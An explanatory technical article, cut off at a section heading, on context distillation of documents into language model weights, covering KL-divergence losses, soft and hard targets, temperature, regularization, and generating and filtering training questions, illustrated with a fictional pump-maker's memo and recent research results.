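# Distilling retrieved documents into a model that never sees them

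## What it means to distill a document into a model

Context distillation trains a language model to answer as if it had a certain text in front of it. A developer gives the text to one model and trains a second model to match the first one's answers without seeing the text. If the text is a document, the second model learns some of its content. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the technique in 2021, using a fixed prompt that made a model more polite and helpful. Researchers began applying it to facts and documents in 2023.

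A memo from Tarnfell, a fictional pump manufacturer, reads: "From 1 June, K4 pumps that fail under warranty go to the Oslo workshop instead of Bergen. Write return code 7318 on the label." An employee asks where to send a K4 that has failed under warranty. A model with the memo in its prompt answers that the pump goes to the Oslo workshop, with return code 7318 on the label. Without the memo, the same model lacks this information, so it might suggest calling the manufacturer or make up an address. After distillation, the model gives the Oslo workshop and the return code without the memo in its prompt.

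A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it computes a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It writes by picking a token from that distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. The distribution depends on the model's weights and the prompt. The weights are the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write.

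Suppose the model has written "Send it to the workshop in" so far. With the memo in the prompt, it puts nearly all of the probability for the next word on "Oslo". Without the memo, it spreads the probability over dozens of cities and gives Oslo very little. The weights are the same in both cases.

Distillation makes that difference permanent. The model with the memo is the teacher, and the model without it is the student, which often starts as an exact copy of the teacher. The developer runs both on the same question and answer text, uses a loss function to measure the gap between their distributions at each token, and adjusts the student's weights to shrink it. Training a working model further in this way is called fine-tuning. After enough questions about the memo, the student also puts its probability on "Oslo".

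The privileged context is the text that the teacher gets and the student does not. The term adapts "privileged information", which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines as any signal available in training but not at test time. The paper credits the idea to Vapnik and Vashist (2009). An answer is open-book if the source text is in the prompt and closed-book if it is not. The goal is a student whose closed-book answers match the teacher's open-book ones.

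In practice, the distilled model only partly matches a model that can read the document. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, distilled twenty research papers, one at a time, into copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with a reference answer. Without access to the paper, the model averaged 0.15 before training and 0.56 after training with their best method, compared with 0.76 when it had access to the paper.

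Answers about research papers can sometimes be guessed, so Cho and colleagues ran a cleaner test with an artificial document. Each of its 64 lines gave a random code for a key, much like the return code in the memo. General knowledge doesn't help with these codes, so a student that gets them right must have learned them in training. With eight-digit codes and the better of two loss functions, the student matched the teacher's accuracy within 100 training steps. Some versions of the training failed on longer and less predictable codes.

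### From fixed prompts to documents

In classical distillation, a small model imitates a large one, and the difference between their weights drives the training. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) points out that in context distillation, the teacher and student start with the same weights and differ only in their inputs. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) likewise defines the technique by its use of one model as both teacher and student, although some researchers also use a larger teacher.

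The first privileged context was a prompt that Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. It contained fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved the model's behaviour, but it took up much of the context window (the limited amount of text that a model can process at once), and the model had to process it every time. So they trained a copy without the prompt, on ordinary text from a large corpus, to match the probability distributions that the original produced with the prompt. The copy did about as well as the prompted original on many of their tests, though human raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

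In *Prompt Injection* (a term that has since come to mean an attack on models), Choi, Jo and colleagues (2022) distilled prompts that a product would attach to every request: a chatbot's persona, the layout of a database, or a task instruction. A new prompt has no training data, so they trained another model to generate suitable inputs. When the model had to translate questions into database queries, its exact-match rate was 14.5% without the database layout, 36.6% after distillation, and 57.9% with the layout in the prompt.

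Snell and colleagues extended distillation to instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Given only an input and no instructions, their student scored 9.0 out of 100 on ten language tasks before distillation and 34.7 afterwards. The teacher, given full instructions, scored 43.4.

Most of this privileged context steered the model towards things it could already do. It could reply politely before anyone wrote fourteen polite conversations. The memo is different because the student has to learn a fact, and steering can't get "7318" out of weights that don't contain it. Database layouts were in between, since a correct query needs the real column names. Choi and colleagues also came close to distilling a document when they used a Wikipedia article on Elon Musk, more than 13,000 tokens long, as a chatbot persona. Their evidence that it worked is a sample conversation they label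 cherry-picked.

*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) provided firmer evidence. It used entity definitions as the privileged context and distilled up to 150 of them at once. The students drew inferences from the definitions more successfully than models that learned them through ordinary fine-tuning. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) then moved to free-form documents, using roughly 200 each of Wikipedia passages, newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

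The second change is that each question may have a different context, whereas Askell and colleagues used one prompt for every input. In *GATES* (2026), for instance, every training question comes with its own document. The student must therefore connect each fact with the questions it helps answer, and nothing in its prompt indicates which document is relevant. The wording of the questions also matters. "Where do they go now?" makes sense only to someone who has the Tarnfell memo. Kujanpää and colleagues had to reformulate their test questions because many of them made no sense without the passage.

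Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) argue in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* that if a model already contains the knowledge needed to answer a question, its distributions with and without the document will be close. Training then has little difference to reduce. A question about what a warranty is would barely change the student's weights, while the question about where K4 pumps go would change them more.

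### Why not train on the memo itself?

An alternative is to fine-tune the model on the memo's text, so that it gets better at predicting the memo's words. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) calls this continual pretraining because it continues the training that built the model.

Fine-tuning a model on a text differs from putting the text in its prompt, as Askell and colleagues illustrate with a list of numbers. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64, whereas one fine-tuned on the same list will do so only when a count is already under way. Fine-tuning changes the model's predictions about text in general, but the Tarnfell employee needs it to answer a question that sounds nothing like a memo.

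Kujanpää and colleagues measured the difference by asking Llama-3-8B closed-book questions about their four collections. Without training on the documents, the model got between 21% and 61% right, depending on the collection. Training on the raw text improved this only a little, to between 31% and 63%. Fine-tuning on question–answer pairs that the model had generated from the passages gave 70% to 90%, and distillation with the same questions gave 80% to 94%.

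The largest gain here comes from training on questions and answers instead of raw text, and distillation adds another 5 to 10 points. So a good part of distillation's lead over document training probably comes from practising on questions rather than from matching the teacher's distributions. Matching the distributions does seem to help in its own right, though. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Where Should a Document Live*, that it worked better than training on next tokens.

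Training on raw text can also damage a model's other skills. When Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on a set of documents, it lost nearly 15 points on an instruction-following test and over 25 on mathematics. Their version of distillation, which uses passages of the documents in place of questions, kept both losses under 5 points.

However, plain training on the prompt's text beat distillation on two of the tasks in Choi and colleagues' study. The student learns only from the teacher's answers to invented inputs, and the researchers blame those inputs, which were of low quality where the task had a complicated format.

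### Why not look the memo up?

The other alternative, retrieval, leaves the weights unchanged. When a question arrives, a search system picks passages that look relevant from a collection of documents and places them in the prompt. The teacher in the Tarnfell example is in effect a model with retrieval whose search has already found the right memo. It gives a grounded answer, meaning that the content comes from a document in the prompt, and the employee can check the answer against that document. If the workshop moves to Trondheim, someone only has to replace the file, whereas the distilled student will keep answering "Oslo" until someone trains it again.

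A model usually answers better with the right document in its prompt than with that document put into its weights. Across five benchmarks, Rakotonirina and colleagues' model averaged 24.9 with no document, 64.5 with the best of their methods for putting the document into its weights, and 73.6 with the correct document in its prompt.

The main argument for distillation is that it saves computation. Retrieval makes the model process the same pages again for every question, while a distilled student processes only the question. Cho and colleagues list technical manuals, scientific literature, legal texts and an organisation's own records as material that people query repeatedly. Snell and colleagues' student used 11 times fewer tokens than its teacher. Choi and colleagues report up to 280 times less computation, but that figure is an estimate for their 13,000-token article, which was too long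 for their hardware to run in a prompt. For a 512-token prompt, they measured about ten times less computation.

These savings don't account for training. Kujanpää and colleagues needed 24 hours on one GPU to distill a collection of about 200 passages into Llama-3-8B. That could be worth the expense for a manual that thousands of engineers consult, but not for a memo that only two people will ask about.

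A distilled model also answers without a search, so it can't be given the wrong passage. Many of the Reddit posts in Kujanpää and colleagues' collection were similar requests for advice, and the search often returned the wrong one. On that collection, the closed-book student scored 79.5% and the untrained model with retrieval scored 78.6%, a difference within the margin of error. On newspaper articles, where the right passage was easier to find, the model with retrieval scored 96.3% and the student 93.6%.

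Distilling a document also makes it harder to restrict who can learn its content. Suppose Tarnfell allows only its warranty staff to open the memo. With retrieval, the search system can enforce that rule by checking who is asking each question and leaving the memo out for everyone else. Once the content is in the student's weights, there is no document to leave out, so anyone who can question the student may get the workshop and the return code, even if the company deletes the memo from its files.

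*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) raises a related worry about ordinary distillation. If a teacher can reproduce its developer's proprietary training data, a student trained on its outputs is exposed to that data, even if nobody intended it. The private material in that case is in the teacher's weights, while in context distillation it is only in the teacher's prompt, which a developer could easily think of as temporary. Context distillation can also happen by accident, for instance when a team trains a model on old transcripts after deleting the documents from them.

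## How the training loss carries facts into the weights

In one training step, the document c might be Tarnfell's service sheet for the K4 pump, which includes the line "Tighten the housing bolts to 16 newton metres." The training question q is how tight the housing bolts on a K4 should be, and the training answer a is "Tighten them to 16 newton metres." The teacher receives all three texts, while the student receives only q and a. Both models have to predict a number after "Tighten them to", but only the teacher has the sheet as input.

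In this step, both models only process an answer that one of them generated beforehand. It matters which model generated it, but the loss has the same form either way. As Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, each model needs only a single pass, because one pass over the text gives its predictions at every position. The developer then updates the student and keeps the teacher's weights fixed.

### The loss at a single token

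The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P_T is the teacher's distribution over the vocabulary V and P_S is the student's, it is

$$D_{KL}(P_T \parallel P_S) = \sum_{v \in V} P_T(v) \log \frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is largest when the student assigns very low probability to a token to which the teacher assigns high probability.

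Kujanpää and colleagues average it over the N tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{KL}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid c, q, s_i) \parallel P_S(\cdot \mid q, s_i)\big)$$

Here s_i is the part of the answer before token i. The document c appears only on the teacher's side. *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025) also matches the models' internal activations. Kujanpää and colleagues tried this briefly and found that matching only the output probabilities was simpler and sufficient.

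To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that only three numbers are possible after "Tighten them to", and that each is one token.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Part of the KL (nats) | Gradient on the student's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.20 | +1.35 | −0.70 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.10 | +0.35 |

The KL divergence is about 1.15 nats. The last column concerns logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a logit rises, and for this loss it equals the student's probability minus the teacher's. Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient, so the logit for "16" goes up and the other two go down. If the logits moved by exactly the amounts in the table, the student's probability for "16" would rise from 0.20 to 0.42 and the loss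 would fall to 0.52. Real updates are less direct because they change weights that also affect many other predictions.

Most tokens in the answer matter far less. After "newton", both models assign a high probability to "metres". If the teacher's probability is 0.99 and the student's is 0.98, with the rest on one other token, the divergence is about 0.003 nats and the gradient is 0.01 in size. The loss on "16" is more than 350 times larger.

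Real documents show a rougher version of this pattern. When Cho and colleagues let untrained students write answers, 81–87% of the tokens were also the teacher's top choice. They also measured the divergence at each token while a model trained on one biomedical article. With their figures converted into nats, the share of tokens with a divergence above about 2 nats fell from 3.8% before training to 1.6% after. In a separate run, the share above about 0.2 nats fell from 52% to 15%. So a few tokens have very large gaps, but about half have some gap worth closing. The gaps were large at words that only the document could supply, such as the name of a protein complex in yeast, and small where the answer repeated the question.

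The loss also reflects differences between teacher and student that have nothing to do with facts. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) gave the teacher worked solutions to maths problems and traced the sources of the divergence. In their smallest model, the content of the solutions accounted for 29.6% of it. A template that switched on step-by-step thinking for the teacher accounted for 55.0%, and the layout and instructions around the solution for the remaining 15.4%. Matching the two models' setups can partly avoid this. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) notes that if both models have the same weights, prompt and settings, the loss starts at zero without the privileged context, so any starting loss with it must come from that context.

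A document in the teacher's prompt changes the wording of its answers as well as their content. A student model trained by Kujanpää and colleagues was asked when a man named Faust became head of an investment company. It gave the right year but began with "According to the text". The student had no text in its prompt, but the teacher did, and the student learned the phrase along with the date.

### How low the loss can go

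Kujanpää and colleagues claim that the KL divergence, averaged over documents, equals the mutual information between the document and the next answer token. Here, mutual information is how much the document reduces uncertainty about the next token for a reader who already has the question and the answer so far.

The KL divergence can't equal the mutual information throughout training, because the divergence falls as the student learns, while the mutual information depends only on the teacher and the documents. In the K4 example, if the question can only be about the K4 sheet, there is no uncertainty about the document, so the mutual information is zero, but the divergence is 1.15 nats.

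The correct relation has another term. Let p(c) be the probability that document c lies behind the question, given only what the student can read. Averaging the teacher's predictions over the documents gives

$$\bar{P}(v) = \sum_c p(c)\, P_T(v \mid c)$$

This is the prediction of a teacher that doesn't know which document applies. Now split the logarithm in the KL divergence:

$$\log \frac{P_T(v \mid c)}{P_S(v)} = \log \frac{P_T(v \mid c)}{\bar{P}(v)} + \log \frac{\bar{P}(v)}{P_S(v)}$$

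Weight both sides by p(c) P_T(v | c) and add up over all documents and tokens. The part that compares each teacher prediction with the average is, by definition, the mutual information I(C; A). The part that compares the average with the student no longer depends on c inside the logarithm, so the weights add up to P̄(v) and leave another KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{KL}(P_T(\cdot \mid c) \parallel P_S)\big] = I(C; A) + D_{KL}(\bar{P} \parallel P_S)$$

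In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity for reasoning problems where the teacher has a reference solution. Training can shrink only the KL divergence on the right-hand side of the identity. This divergence reaches zero when the student's predictions exactly match those of the averaged teacher. Hossain and colleagues prove that such a student is the best possible one. Kujanpää and colleagues' equation holds only when the divergence is zero.

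Suppose Tarnfell also makes a K6, whose housing bolts need 10 newton metres, and the training question is just "How tight should the housing bolts be?" Half the time the teacher has the K4 sheet and gives "16" a probability of 0.90. The other half it has the K6 sheet and gives "10" a probability of 0.90. The student's prompt is the same in both cases. If the student starts from the probabilities in the table, its average loss is 0.85 nats. Of this, 0.46 is mutual information, and training can remove only the other 0.39. The loss is lowest when the student gives "16" and "10" 0.475 each. If the teacher is always certain, the student ends up at an even split, with a minimum loss of log 2, about 0.69 nats. An employee who asks the student this question about a K4 will get the wrong torque about half the time.

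Training doesn't settle at this point, either. When the teacher is certain and the student is evenly split, each example from the K4 sheet still pushes "16" up and "10" down with gradients of size 0.5, and each example from the K6 sheet does the reverse. These pushes cancel on average, but Yang and colleagues argue that they don't fully cancel in practice, because each update starts from wherever the previous one left the weights. In their own runs, accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined, which they blame on the accumulated drift.

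The loss can be large even when the student can learn nothing from it. *PAST* (2026) constructs a task in which a model writes a string of binary digits and succeeds if they are all the same. The student picks each digit at random. The teacher sees the student's finished string and writes its last digit at every position, so it always succeeds. But the student can't predict the last digit from what it has written so far. Averaged over the two possible last digits, the teacher gives 0 and 1 equal probability, as the student already does. The loss is 0.69 nats at every position, but the initial student already minimizes it. For a string of ten digits, that student succeeds about 0.2% of the time.

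*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, connects the problem to older work on imitation learning, where researchers call it the imitation gap. When an expert has information that the learner lacks, the learner can only copy the expert's average behaviour across the situations that look the same to the learner.

For documents, making the question more specific often solves this problem. "How tight should the housing bolts on a K4 be?" refers to only one sheet, so the mutual information is zero and the loss can, in principle, also reach zero. Cho and colleagues had the same problem with a human-written question about a research paper, "how are rare words defined?", and added the paper's title to such questions.

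The answer's wording can also change which token the student can't reliably predict. If the teacher's answers begin "On a K4, tighten them to", the words before the number identify the sheet, so the student's unavoidable loss falls at "K4" instead of at "16". The student still can't tell which pump the employee has, but it can learn to give the correct torque after each pump's name, and the employee can notice if it names the wrong pump.

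To reach zero loss on an unambiguous question, the student must memorize the answer, since no general rule leads from "K4" to "16". Yang and colleagues treat memorization as a failure because they want a model to reason better, and memorizing which solution goes with which problem doesn't help it with new problems. They also argue that a problem has many valid solutions, so the student should count as uncertain about the solution even when the training set contains only one per problem. That is reasonable for new problems, but a student with enough capacity could still memorize every pairing in a fixed training set and bring the loss to zero. A developer who aims to teach a document's facts wants this memorization.

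### Full distributions or sampled answers

A developer can also train the student on the words the teacher writes (hard targets) instead of the teacher's full probability distributions (soft targets). *Doc-to-LoRA* describes context distillation with hard targets, in which the developer samples an answer from the teacher and trains the student to produce it from the question alone.

Hard targets give a noisy estimate of the soft-target gradient. With a hard target, the gradient on the sampled token is the student's probability minus 1, and the gradient on every other token is the student's probability. If the teacher's sample is "16", the gradients on "16", "10" and "14" are −0.80, +0.40 and +0.40. If it is "10", they are +0.20, −0.60 and +0.40, and the update pushes the student towards a wrong torque. Averaged over many samples from the teacher's distribution, the hard-target gradients come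 to −0.70, +0.35 and +0.35, the same as the soft-target ones. Snell and colleagues chose soft targets to reduce this noise but found that full distributions over 50,000 to 100,000 tokens took up too much memory, so they approximated each distribution with 100 sampled tokens.

The noise affects tokens that have nothing to do with the document. Suppose the teacher and student would both start the answer with "Tighten" 60% of the time and "Torque" 40% of the time. The gradient from soft targets is zero because the two models already match. A hard target of "Tighten" pushes the student towards always using that word. Kujanpää and colleagues argue that many such small disturbances slow training and cause the model to forget other things.

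Their results support the claim about speed. On newspaper articles, a model trained on soft targets answered 93.0% of test questions correctly with 20 training questions per test question, while one trained on hard targets needed 200 to reach 93.3%. Cho and colleagues' results are less favourable to soft targets. When they trained on one fixed set of teacher answers about research papers, hard targets did better than soft ones with Llama-3.1-8B (0.485 against 0.442) but worse with Qwen3-8B (0.373 against 0.409).

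Soft targets seem to work better with fresh answers. Cho and colleagues also tried sampling new answers from the teacher at every step, using Llama-3.1-8B and biomedical articles. The soft-target score rose from 0.399 to 0.464, while the hard-target score stayed about the same (0.446 to 0.441). Their fixed answers had little variety because they always took the teacher's most likely token, whereas Kujanpää and colleagues deliberately used varied answers. That may explain part of the disagreement, but the two groups also used different models, documents and other training settings.

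The evidence on forgetting is just as mixed. Kujanpää and colleagues' model scored 38.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, before training on documents. Afterward it averaged 34.0% with soft targets and 31.9% with hard ones. Hard targets preserved more in Cho and colleagues' Llama model, whose average over six general benchmarks fell from 0.517 to 0.444 with hard targets and to 0.400 with soft ones.

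### Temperature and the direction of the divergence

Kujanpää and colleagues flatten both distributions before comparing them. They divide every logit by a temperature T:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u / T)}$$

where z_v is the logit of token v. At their setting of T = 2, this amounts to taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The teacher's 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. Very unlikely tokens gain the most. A teacher that gives 0.99 to "16", 0.0099 to "10" and 0.0001 to "14" ends up with about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.009. The loss now gives more weight to how the teacher ranks the wrong answers, so the student learns more about which answers to avoid. Lowering T from 2 to 1 reduced accuracy by between 1.1 and 2.3 points on their four collections.

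Sampling has its own temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. Kujanpää and colleagues used a high value, 1.5, which occasionally produces garbled or wrong text. Soft targets can tolerate these errors. If a training answer says "Tighten them to 10", a student trained on hard targets learns "10", while one trained on soft targets learns the teacher's distribution, which still favours "16". On the Reddit collection, the more varied answers lowered the hard-target score from 69.8% to 64.1%.

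The developer also has to choose the direction of the divergence. The formula used so far is the forward KL, which weights each term by the teacher's probabilities. The reverse KL swaps the two distributions, so the student's probabilities weight each term. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) lists both as options, along with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between them.

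Reverse KL is a poor choice for facts the student has no inkling of. Cho and colleagues derive its gradient on the logit of a token v:

$$P_S(v) \left[ \log \frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)} - D_{KL}(P_S \parallel P_T) \right]$$

Reverse KL scales the gradient on a token by the student's own probability for that token. This does little harm in the torque example, where the student already gives "16" a probability of 0.20 and the gradient is −0.57, compared with −0.70 for forward KL. But suppose the missing token is part of a return code, and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.99 while the student gives it 0.001, with the rest of the probability on one alternative token in both cases. The forward gradient is then about −0.99 and the reverse gradient about −0.01. The same student minimizes both losses, but training with reverse KL takes much longer to reach it.

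In Cho and colleagues' test with random codes, forward KL worked better than reverse KL. Forward KL taught the eight-digit codes within 100 steps, while reverse KL was still improving after 400. Having the teacher write the answers didn't fix this. Kujanpää and colleagues found a smaller gap between the two losses, of 1.0 to 3.5 points at temperature T = 2 and 3.5 to 6.8 points at T = 1. A higher temperature raises the student's probability for the missing token, so it could plausibly reduce reverse KL's disadvantage.

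### Protecting the model's other skills

Nothing in the loss so far tells the student to keep its other abilities. Kujanpää and colleagues add a regularizing term, meaning an extra loss that discourages unwanted changes. They take instructions i and responses r that have nothing to do with the documents, and penalize the student for departing from the original model on them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \frac{1}{N_R} \sum_{j=1}^{N_R} D_{KL}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid i, r_{1..j-1}) \parallel P_S(\cdot \mid i, r_{1..j-1})\big)$$

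N_R is the number of tokens in the response. Neither model has a document here, so the term is zero at the start and grows only if training on the documents changes how the student responds to these instructions.

The researchers filled half of each training batch with examples from Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and responses. The model's MMLU-Pro average recovered from 34.0% to 37.2%, close to the original 38.3%. Accuracy on the documents changed little; the largest drop was 1.2 points, on Amazon reviews. The extra examples add computation to training, so the researchers left this loss term out of their first experiments.

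The method assumes that the instructions are unrelated to the documents. If the Tülu 3 half of the batch included a question about K4 housing bolts, the regularizing term would train the student to keep its old guesses of 10 and 14.

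## Turning documents into training questions

The loss compares teacher and student only on the answers in the training set, so the training questions determine which parts of a document the student can learn. Suppose the K4 service sheet also includes the line "Replace the shaft seal every 4,000 hours", but every training question is about the housing bolts. Deleting that line would barely change the teacher's probabilities at any token of any answer. The student would therefore get practically the same updates and know as little about the seal with the line as without it.

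Soft targets loosen this rule slightly, because they include words the teacher might have used but didn't. If the teacher is asked what maintenance a K4 needs, it might write about bolts but give a probability of 0.3 to starting with the seal. The student would learn that the seal needs attention, but not the 4,000 hours, because the teacher predicts that number only after the answer has mentioned the seal.

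To test how the initial KL divergence between teacher and student affects training, Kujanpää and colleagues sorted training answers into five equal groups by that divergence and trained a separate copy of Llama-3-8B on each group. On newspaper articles, accuracy was 66.8% with the smallest-divergence group, 84.1% with the second-largest and 79.8% with the largest, so a larger divergence isn't always more useful. The researchers caution that these are only correlations.

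Training on questions about some facts can also improve answers about others. *DKL* (2026) trained models on a book's text together with questions about its first three chapters, and adding those questions improved answers about chapters four and five as well. But the questions may have taught the models to use what they had already learned from the text, and a student that trains only on questions and answers never sees that text.

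### Generating questions and answers

Kujanpää and colleagues show a model one passage and ask for up to five challenging trivia questions that make sense to someone who can't see the text. They repeat this until they have 30 training questions for every test question, or roughly 150 per passage. The question writer never sees the test questions. The model then answers each training question with the passage in its prompt, and the teacher and student both process the result.

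Repeated requests are only useful if the replies differ, so the researchers sample questions at a temperature of 1.5. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model given the K4 sheet would generate a question about the bolts with probability 0.90, the oil with 0.09 and the seal with 0.01. A temperature of 1.5 changes these to about 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04. The chance that none of 30 questions is about the seal falls from 74% to 30%. This example is simplified, because temperature acts on individual tokens, not topics.

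The researchers sample the answers at temperature 1.5 too. The resulting mistakes do less harm with soft targets because the sampled answer is only an input, and the student can even learn to recover from them. After the faulty text "Tighten them to 10 newton metres", a teacher that has the sheet may put some probability on a correction, and the student learns to do the same. Kujanpää and colleagues compare this to DAgger, an older imitation-learning method in which an expert shows the learner what to do in situations the learner has got itself into. But if the teacher misses the mistake and continues as if 10 were right, the student learns to do that too.

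Varied answers helped modestly. Lowering the answer temperature to 0.25 reduced scores by 2.5 points on Amazon reviews and by less than 1 point on each of the other three collections.

Larger models didn't always write better training data. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers for the 8-billion-parameter student, the student's accuracy on Amazon reviews fell from 86.1% to 84.8%. The researchers suspect that some of the training went into matching an unfamiliar style. Only their smallest student, with 3 billion parameters, did better with a larger model's answers, going from 65.6% to 69.5% on Reddit posts.

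### How many facts the questions reach

Imagine a document with 100 facts and a question writer that picks one of them at random each time. A single question misses a given fact with probability 0.99, so n questions all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. The expected number of missed facts is

$$100 \times 0.99^{n}$$

With 100 questions, about 37 facts get no question. With 300, about 5 get none, and it takes about 460 to bring the expected number below 1. Even with 300, about 15 more facts get only one question each, which may not be enough for the student to learn them.

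Kujanpää and colleagues' results level off similarly. On newspaper articles, accuracy was 83.0% with five training questions per test question, 93.7% with 30, 96.5% with 100 and 96.8% with 200.

Their largest runs, called PD XL (PD is short for prompt distillation), used 200 questions instead of 30. Both setups also included the Tülu 3 examples that protect the model's other skills. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.4% on Amazon reviews, from 92.9% to 95.9% on newspaper articles, from 94.5% to 96.2% on Wikipedia passages, and from 79.0% to 80.3% on Reddit posts. The MMLU-Pro average also rose slightly, from 37.2% to 37.9%.

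The researchers describe PD XL as scaling up fact coverage, but they didn't count the facts that their questions covered. They also switched to Bonito, a model that specializes in writing questions from documents, and trained on each question once instead of about ten times. The number of questions still looks like the main cause of PD XL's gain. In the newspaper test above, where Bonito wrote all the questions, going from 30 to 200 questions added 3.1 points, about the same as PD XL's gain on that collection. Replacing Llama with Bonito added only 0.5 points when both wrote 100 questions. More training is an unlikely explanation, since 200 questions used once make fewer training examples than 30 used ten times.

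Extra questions can help by covering new facts or by asking about the same fact in new words. *AFCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) separated the two effects by training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about Wikipedia facts, with the same amount of training in every run. It used ordinary next-token training, not distillation. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model scored 23.1% before training and 27.0% after training on all the facts with several questions for some of them. It scored 25.7% when each fact had only one question, and 24.8% when half the facts were dropped to ask more about the rest. Both effects therefore matter, and in this comparison losing half the facts hurt more than losing the rewordings.

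Models that write questions from a document tend to miss certain kinds of facts. Wang and colleagues checked which facts survived when a model rewrote Wikipedia passages or turned them into questions, without instructions about which facts to include. Two existing methods covered 73.0% and 77.0% of the facts, but only 61.2% and 66.5% in documents with more than 100 facts. The researchers inspected 200 of the missing facts, which were often people and places mentioned only in passing, single entries in lists and tables, or exact dates. For example, a question might ask about an award in general but not about who won it in a particular year.

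This unevenness makes extra questions much less effective. Suppose half of the 100 facts are prominent and get 90% of the questions. Then 300 questions miss about 28 facts instead of 5, and nearly all of those are obscure. Doubling to 600 questions still leaves about 15 facts uncovered. The K4's torque might well be among them, since a service sheet is likely to put it in a table.

One remedy is to list the facts before writing any questions. Wang and colleagues have a model extract facts, with separate instructions for tables, lists and ordinary prose. The model then receives one fact at a time and writes questions whose answer is that fact. Together with other formats such as summaries, this raised coverage to 85.1% overall and 82.5% for the densest documents. The extractor found 87.6% of the facts in a sample of 500 articles, so its lists have gaps too. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries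 via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) uses a looser version, which condenses a document into short factual sentences and requests ten questions for each group of up to 20 sentences. If each question used only one sentence, a single round would leave half of a full group unused.

These extra steps may not always be worth the trouble. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated large amounts of training text with a small set of carefully written prompts and outperformed several more elaborate methods. The paper found that multi-stage prompting can lose its advantage once the simple prompts are good enough. Generators trained by reinforcement learning did well on small amounts of data, but their output became repetitive as the amount grew.

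Coverage also doesn't guarantee learning. After training on the full set of formats, Wang and colleagues' model answered only 5.6% of the questions in SimpleQA, a difficult test of short factual answers.

### Filtering out wrong answers

A teacher can misread a document even with it in the prompt. Given the correct passage, Kujanpää and colleagues' model correctly answered about 98% of the test questions on newspaper articles and Wikipedia passages, but only 84.3% of those on Reddit posts. If its training answers were equally unreliable, it passed on a fair number of errors.

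*GATES* filters answers by agreement. The teacher reads the document and answers each question eight times. If fewer than four final answers agree, the student doesn't train on the question. Otherwise, it trains on the responses that reached the most common answer. A keyword filter also removes responses that refer to the document, since the student won't have it.

With this filter, a 4-billion-parameter student answered 62% of held-out questions about mathematical documents correctly, compared with 54% without it and 46% before training. The test had only 50 questions, so the filter's advantage is four answers. The student also averaged higher with the filter on four public mathematics benchmarks, at 35.4% compared with 31.1%. Both runs used questions that had already passed a stricter agreement test, so the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of filtering. The researchers think the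 filter also helps by removing solutions that only work for someone who can reread the document.

Filtering by agreement removes occasional errors but not consistent misreadings. If a question asks for the K4's torque and the teacher reads the K6 row of the table in seven of eight attempts, the filter keeps the wrong answer, "10", and discards the one correct response. Soft targets also pass on the error if the teacher assigns the most probability to "10". *GATES* trained mainly on hard targets, so its filter may have had more occasional errors to remove than it would have had with soft targets.

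Filtering also reduces coverage. If a developer can collect only 300 teacher answers, sampling eight per question allows only 37 questions. In the example with 100 equally likely facts, 37 questions would miss about 69 facts, while 300 would miss about 5. The filter then removes questions where the teacher's answers disagree, probably including many about the dense tables and obscure details that question writers already neglect.

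Checking each item once takes less compute. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* uses a model to judge whether each question is valid and its answer correct. Wang and colleagues check each extracted fact against its source, but skipping this step lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points on PopQA and 0.14 on SimpleQA. In their sample, 94.1% of extracted facts were correct, so there may have been few errors to remove.

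If correct answers are available, the developer can put them in the teacher's prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a student reached 89% accuracy when its teacher had both the article and a worked answer, and 75% when the teacher had only the article. However, someone has to supply the worked answers.

### Splitting the document

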